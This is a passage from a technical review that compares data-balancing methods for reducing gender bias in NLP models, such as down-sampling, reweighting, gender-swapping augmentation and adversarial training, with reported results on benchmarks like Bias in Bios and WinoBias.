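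Human readers have the same difficulty. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of events, annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. A model trained on such annotations gets worse information about men from the same number of texts. For a yes-or-no label that is wrong at random with probability $\rho$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\rho)^2$. If 20% of men's labels and 10% of women's were wrong, the model would need about 1.8 times as many texts by men as by women. Wrong labels in the test data would also add to the measured gap, since even a perfect classifier would appear to fail on 20% of the men's texts and 10% of the women's.

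The same label can also mean different things depending on the writer's gender. Bayerl et al. (2024), in *Gender rating gap in online review*, found across 1.2 billion observations that women give higher ratings than men, although their real attitudes are generally similar. A woman's four-star review may therefore express the same opinion as a man's slightly lower rating, and a model given only the text cannot predict both ratings correctly.

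**A few individuals may dominate.** A thousand recordings of 20 women contain less variety than a thousand recordings of 500 men. Survey statisticians describe this with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho_s},$$

where $m$ is the number of recordings per person and $\rho_s$ is the correlation between recordings of the same person. With $\rho_s = 0.2$, the women's recordings are worth about 93 independent ones and the men's about 833. The formula is for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to training, but it shows how equal counts can hide a large imbalance. Thelwall avoided the problem by allowing one review per reviewer. When recordings are scarce, a researcher who must down-sample can cut the number per speaker first and keep as many different speakers as possible.

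## Alternatives that keep more of the data

Down-sampling is one of several ways to weaken the link between gender and a label. Researchers can also change how much each text counts, repeat or rewrite texts, choose more carefully which ones to remove, or train several models on different subsets. Some of these methods keep every text, but on Bias in Bios they do not always outperform down-sampling.

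### Reweighting

During training, a model adjusts itself to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each text by a weight, so that training reduces $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\ell_i$ instead of the plain average. The weights follow from the training objectives that Han, Baldwin and Cohn set out. With two genders, and scaled so that the average weight is 1, they are

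$$w^{\text{overall}} = \frac{n}{2\,n_{*,g}}, \qquad w^{\text{within-label}} = \frac{n_{y,*}}{2\,n_{y,g}}, \qquad w^{\text{joint}} = \frac{n}{2|C|\,n_{y,g}}.$$

Among the 7,700 invented biographies of professors, nurses and surgeons, 90 of the 1,000 nurses are men. With within-label weights, each male nurse counts 5.6 times and each female nurse 0.55 times. With joint weights, each male nurse counts 14.3 times and each male professor 0.39 times.

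Weighted texts are worth less than the same number of equally weighted ones, because a few of them dominate the total. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

By this measure, the invented data is equivalent to about 5,600 biographies with within-label weights and 1,470 with joint weights. Down-sampling to the same two targets leaves 1,386 and 540 biographies. The formula is only a rough guide to training, but it suggests that weighting should work better than down-sampling for both targets.

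On Bias in Bios, they did so for only one of them. Without balancing, the table gives an accuracy of 82.3% and a root mean square of the TPR gaps of 16.0 percentage points.

| Target | Reweighting | Down-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 82.3 / 15.6 | 82.1 / 15.9 |
| Within-label | 75.7 / 13.9 | 79.4 / 9.7 |
| Joint | 74.7 / 7.4 | 66.1 / 10.9 |

For joint balancing, down-sampling left so few biographies that reweighting performed much better. The within-label result is harder to explain. Han, Baldwin and Cohn write that down-sampling is less accurate overall than reweighting, but here down-sampling was 3.7 points more accurate with a seventh of the data, and its gap was also smaller.

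The settings may be responsible. The learning rate listed for the reweighted model, which controls the size of each training step, is a hundredth of the standard model's. Any reweighted model with at least 73.7% accuracy on validation data was also acceptable under the tuning rule. If the researchers picked these settings for joint balancing and reused them, the within-label model may have been badly tuned. On their tweets about happy and sad moods, where the two balancing targets coincide, reweighting did better than down-sampling on both measures. It had 74.0% accuracy and a gap of 21.5, compared with 71.9% and 23.2 for down-sampling.

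### Why weights can stop working

A model large enough to fit all its training data can make the loss on every text almost zero, whatever the weights. Suppose there are two labels, and let $s$ be the model's log-odds for the true label of a text. Once $s$ is large, the loss on that text is about $e^{-s}$, and a weight changes it to

$$w\,e^{-s} = e^{-(s-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering $s$ by 2.3. That is more than half of $s$ when $s$ is 4, but $s$ keeps growing if training continues, and 2.3 is less than 5% of $s$ once it reaches 50. The boundary between the labels then depends only on the nearest texts, as in Chaudhuri and colleagues' analysis. Down-sampling can still move the boundary by changing which texts are nearest.

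Early stopping or regularisation keeps $s$ small and preserves the effect of the weights. Han, Baldwin and Cohn's classifier was probably too small to fit its training data perfectly, which may be why joint weights worked so well. The result might not carry over to a large language model fine-tuned for many passes.

### Oversampling

Oversampling repeats texts about the less common gender in each occupation, which makes Bias in Bios about a quarter larger. Orgad and colleagues compared oversampling with down-sampling and scrubbing, both when fine-tuning RoBERTa and when training only a classification layer on the frozen encoder.

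| Training data | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Gap-share correlation | Sum of TPR gaps | Accuracy, frozen | Gap-share correlation | Sum of TPR gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 0.76 | 2.39 | 82.4% | 0.84 | 3.09 |
| Down-sampled | 86.1% | 0.32 | 1.60 | 83.1% | 0.16 | 1.62 |
| Oversampled | 85.2% | 0.73 | 2.15 | 81.5% | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| Scrubbed | 85.1% | 0.70 | 2.02 | 80.7% | 0.81 | 3.15 |

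With fine-tuning, oversampling hardly changed the gap-share correlation and reduced the summed gap by only a tenth. It also made gender easier to extract from the encoder, raising the compression score from 4.12 to 8.52. When the researchers then trained a new classification layer on the original data, the summed gap rose to 2.59, slightly above the 2.48 of the model never trained on balanced data.

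With the frozen encoder, oversampling halved the summed gap, about as much as down-sampling did. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same examples of a scarce group encourages a model to learn correlations. Memorisation would explain why this happens mainly with fine-tuning. Only about 15% of surgeons are women, so a fine-tuned model would be trained on each female surgeon's biography nearly six times per pass and 57 times in ten passes. A model with 120 million parameters can memorise those biographies instead of learning to recognise female surgeons in general. A single linear layer has far less capacity to memorise, and for such a layer duplicating examples works much like giving them more weight.

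The loss of about one point in accuracy may come partly from the test set. It was also down-sampled, so its mix of occupations was closer to that of the down-sampled training data than to that of the oversampled data.

### Scrubbing

Scrubbing keeps every biography and requires a list of gender words but no gender labels. In the fine-tuned model, it lowered the summed TPR gap by 16%, half as much as down-sampling did, and the gap-share correlation barely changed. With the frozen encoder, it did not help, and the summed gap in false positive rates rose from 0.087 to 0.112.

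Yet scrubbing removed far more gender information than down-sampling did. A probe guessed gender correctly for 68.8% of people after scrubbing and 90.7% on the original text. Orgad and colleagues explain that scrubbing, unlike down-sampling, leaves gender correlated with occupation, so any remaining clue to gender is still a clue to occupation.

The one advantage of scrubbing is that its benefit lasts. After the researchers trained new classification layers on the original data, the summed TPR gap was 1.99 for the encoder fine-tuned on scrubbed text and 2.16 for the one fine-tuned on down-sampled text. Someone who plans to reuse an encoder may therefore prefer scrubbing, even though down-sampling gives the better classifier at first.

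### Gender-swapping augmentation

Gender-swapping augmentation adds a copy of each text with the gendered words exchanged, so "she is a surgeon" also appears as "he is a surgeon". In the combined data, the swapped words are independent of everything else in the text, including unlabelled features, whereas down-sampling makes gender independent only of the labels.

Orgad and colleagues tested gender swapping on coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words refer to the same person. They trained models on OntoNotes, a collection of 625,000 sentences, and tested them on WinoBias. Half of the WinoBias sentences match occupational stereotypes, as when "she" refers to a secretary, and half contradict them. Without swapping, F1 was 6.6 points higher on the stereotypical half. Swapping cut the difference to 2.3 points, and F1 on ordinary OntoNotes text rose from 76.4 to 77.2. Removing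 names without swapping had no such benefit.

Much of the improvement also remained after a new classification layer was trained on the original data. The difference was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for a model trained without swapping. Down-sampling lost more of its benefit in the equivalent test on biographies, although the two tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

Swapping does not remove every gap between real women and men. In the invented biographies, it makes "he" and "she" equally common beside mentions of work with children. But those mentions still predict nursing, so a model that relies on them will still miss more real female surgeons than male ones.

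### Swapping fewer texts

Gender-swapping every text can double the size of a dataset. Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, limit this growth by swapping only texts that clearly concern a woman or a man. Their program searches for grammatical patterns that contain a gendered word, such as a subject ("my mother") or a possessive with a noun ("his name"). When it assigned a gender, it was correct for 99.6% of texts in Bias in Bios, but for only 81.8% in a large set of online comments.

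They fine-tuned BERT on three hate speech datasets. The first two gap columns give the difference between women and men, in percentage points, in the share of offensive posts recognised. The next two give the same difference for harmless posts. In each pair, the first column is for the model without augmentation, and the second lists the results for full swapping and then selective swapping.

| Dataset | Offensive posts, no swapping | Full / selective | Harmless posts, no swapping | Full / selective | Training texts: none / full / selective |
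|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 9.3 | 7.2 / 3.9 | −8.6 | −5.0 / −6.0 | 13,000 / 26,000 / 16,000 |
| Davidson | 2.0 | 2.4 / 2.1 | −8.3 | −7.5 / −5.3 | 20,000 / 38,000 / 24,000 |
| SBIC | 3.3 | 1.1 / 1.7 | −10.9 | −6.8 / −3.2 | 28,000 / 56,000 / 36,000 |

The unmodified models labelled posts about women as offensive too readily. Both kinds of swapping reduced this tendency in most cases, and average accuracy over the two labels never fell by more than 1.6 points. Selective swapping had the smaller gap in four of the six comparisons while adding only 20% to 30% more text. Sobhani and Delany averaged three random splits and give no margins of error, so there is stronger evidence that selective swapping works about as well with less added text than that it works better.

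### Swapped text for language models

Swapping can also produce a balanced corpus for a language model before anyone uses it for a particular task. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued the pre-training of BERT on about 3,200 news sentences and their swapped copies. Each contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations. They then measured how strongly the model preferred one pronoun in sentences such as one about someone who dreams of being an engineer:

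$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|.$$

Here $M$ is the number of occupations and $N$ is the number of sentence patterns. The score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, so the typical preference for one pronoun shrank from a factor of 2.4 to 1.06. Accuracy on a film review task hardly changed. But the test used the same 60 occupations as the training sentences, so it does not show whether the model would also treat other occupations more evenly.

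Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, used stricter controls, which were copies of the same models fine-tuned on a similar amount of the original text. That text came from 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) of news, web pages and Wikipedia, in which 72% of the gendered words were male. They replaced some sentences about men with versions about women, rather than adding the new versions alongside the originals. They also removed strongly stereotyped sentences, so their results do not isolate the effect of swapping.

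These results are for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. In the "checked" version, a language model helped choose the replacement words and filtered out unsuitable sentences.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original text | Simple swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (ideal 0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (ideal 0) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
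| Male words after male-stereotyped jobs | 79% | 80% | 36% | 53% |
| Female words after female-stereotyped jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |

On the three standard tests, fine-tuning on the swapped data gave better results than no fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on the original text helped more. The altered data had a clear effect only on a sentence-completion test that Görge and colleagues designed themselves (the last two rows), and that effect was mixed. The models wrote about women more often after every kind of job, including those already stereotyped as female, because the replacements ran in one direction only.

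Fine-tuning on either the original or the altered text lowered this model's score on a general common-sense test from 60.0% to about 54%, so swapping does not seem to have caused the loss.

### Where swapping fails

Swapping genders can make a true sentence false. In one training pair from Hossain and colleagues, Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary, becomes "Cynthia Geithner", and "this guy" becomes "this feminine". A swapped biography may describe a man who attended a women's college or a woman who won a men's championship. Such errors matter little in a model that only predicts occupations, but more in a language model that people will ask about facts.

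Swapping gendered words to balance the data often introduces errors. Görge and colleagues had one person check 100 sentences from each method, counting a decision not to swap as correct when swapping would have caused an error. Only 40% of the simple method's decisions were correct, compared with 77% when filters for political and historical sentences and checks of grammar and context were added.

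Swapping the gender in a text may also make its label wrong. A sexist remark about women can become harmless or merely odd when it is about men, but the swapped copy keeps the label "offensive".

In languages with grammatical gender, changing the gender of a person in a sentence also requires changing the words that agree with it. In Spanish, "the tired doctor" changes from "el médico cansado" to "la médica cansada", with a new form for the article, noun and adjective. Many nouns for objects are also masculine or feminine, and their gender must stay the same. Down-sampling avoids these problems because it leaves the remaining texts as they were written.

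### Choosing which texts to remove

Random removal treats a stereotyped text and an unremarkable one alike. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) instead estimated how much each document contributes to a bias score. Their score measured, for example, whether science words lie closer to male words and arts words closer to female ones. Retraining without each document in turn would take far too long, so they used influence functions, which approximate the result. In general form, removing document $z$ from $n$ documents changes a bias score $B$ by about

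$$\Delta B \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla B^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z).$$

The last factor is the document's pull on the model's parameters. $H$ is the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the parameters would move without that pull, and $\nabla B$ converts the movement into a change in bias. Brunet and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia and New York Times articles, and its estimates closely matched the bias they measured after removing documents and retraining.

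Removing the most influential documents could therefore lower a bias score while discarding much less data than equalising counts would. But it lowers the score the researcher chose, and other measures of bias may not fall with it. The evidence also comes from word embeddings. Fine-tuned language models are much more complex, and their $H$ is too large to compute exactly.

Statistical matching removes as many texts as down-sampling but chooses them by content. For each female surgeon, the researcher keeps the male surgeon whose biography is most similar, apart from gender words, and discards the remaining men. Suppose that the 900 male surgeons and 900 female nurses in the original invented data mention children as often as those in the smaller sample:

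| | Random down-sampling | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses who mention children | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Male nurses | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Female surgeons | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Male surgeons | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Matching makes the biographies in each occupation more like those of its minority gender. In this example, mentions of children become equally common in nurses' and surgeons' biographies, so they no longer help a model tell the two jobs apart. Features in real data will rarely balance this exactly. Matching can also remove useful information, since work with children may be a real difference between the jobs. It also requires a good measure of similarity between texts, which is difficult to find when two biographies can differ in thousands of ways.

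### Voting over several balanced subsets

A researcher can also down-sample several times, using a different part of the larger groups each time. With the 2,000 invented biographies, the researcher can split the 900 male surgeons into nine sets of 100 and do the same with the 900 female nurses. Nine models each train on a different set of male surgeons and a different set of female nurses, plus the same 100 female surgeons and 100 male nurses. The models then vote on each new biography. Each model trains on balanced data, and together they use all 2,000 texts.

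Voting among the nine models reduces the variation caused by randomly choosing which male surgeons to keep. It does not reduce variation from the choice of female surgeons, because all nine models are trained on the same 100. Using the classifier also takes nine times as much computation, unless the researcher trains one more model to reproduce the result of the vote.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, used this idea to classify types of gender bias in Chinese sentences. They had 4,172 biased sentences and 21,418 unbiased ones, so the imbalance was between labels, not genders. They split the unbiased sentences into five parts and combined each part with the biased sentences, for a ratio of about one to one. They then trained a copy of a seven-billion-parameter language model on each of these five sets and a sixth copy on all the data, and accepted an answer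 if more than three of the six copies gave it.

The system's F1 score for this task was 0.453, compared with 0.646 for the competition's winner. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to settings they had not tuned for the task and to an imbalance between the types of bias, which they had not corrected. They do not report any single model's score, so it is unclear whether voting helped.

### Adversarial training

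Adversarial training keeps all the data and changes what the model learns to represent. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict gender from the main model's internal numbers, while the main model learns both to do its task and to make the adversary fail:

$$\min_{M}\max_{A}\;\big[\ell_{\text{task}}(M) - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{gender}}(M,A)\big].$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding gender and less on the task. On Bias in Bios, Han, Baldwin and Cohn report 81.1% accuracy and a TPR gap of 12.7 points. Both figures fall between those for no balancing and within-label down-sampling. Using three adversaries instead of one made almost no difference. On the tweets, three adversaries gave higher accuracy (74.5%) and a smaller gap (18.5 points) than down-sampling, but training took 109 times as long as for the standard model. Han, Baldwin and Cohn note that later work got better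 results from this version with more tuning.

Researchers can also combine the two methods. On the tweets, down-sampling with three adversaries reduced the gap to 14.3 points, a smaller gap than either method achieved alone. On the biographies, the combination was no better than down-sampling by itself.

By contrast, another of their models uses gender explicitly. It has one shared encoder and one for each gender. At test time it averages the two gender-specific encoders, so it doesn't need gender labels then. Without balancing or discarding any biographies, it reached 80.8% accuracy with a gap of 11.6. The gap was smaller than with one adversary, but accuracy was slightly lower. On the tweets, averaging hardly reduced the gap.

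### The methods compared

The figures in this table come from different models and test sets, so each should be compared only with others from the same source. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, relative to the same model without the method.

| Method | Data kept | Gender labels needed for training | Accuracy | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-label down-sampling | 14% or about 75% of Bias in Bios, depending on the variant | Yes | −2.9 (Han, Baldwin and Cohn); 0 (Orgad and colleagues) | TPR gap 16.0 to 9.7; sum 2.39 to 1.60 |
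| Within-label reweighting | All | Yes | −6.6 | TPR gap 16.0 to 13.9 |
| Joint reweighting | All | Yes | −7.6 | TPR gap 16.0 to 7.4 |
| Oversampling | All, with repeats | Yes | −0.9 | Sum 2.39 to 2.15; 3.09 to 1.55 with a frozen encoder |
| Scrubbing | All texts, without gender words | No, but a word list | −1.0 | Sum 2.39 to 2.02; no improvement with a frozen encoder |
| Gender-swapping | All, plus copies | No, but a word list | +0.8 F1 in coreference; −1.6 to −0.2 for hate speech | Stereotype difference 6.6 to 2.3 in coreference; mixed for language models |
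| Removing influential documents | Nearly all | No, but a bias score | No comparable figure | Lower bias score in word embeddings |
| Matching | As much as down-sampling | Yes | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Voting over balanced subsets | Up to all, spread over several models | Yes | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Adversarial training | All | Yes | −1.2 | TPR gap 16.0 to 12.7 |
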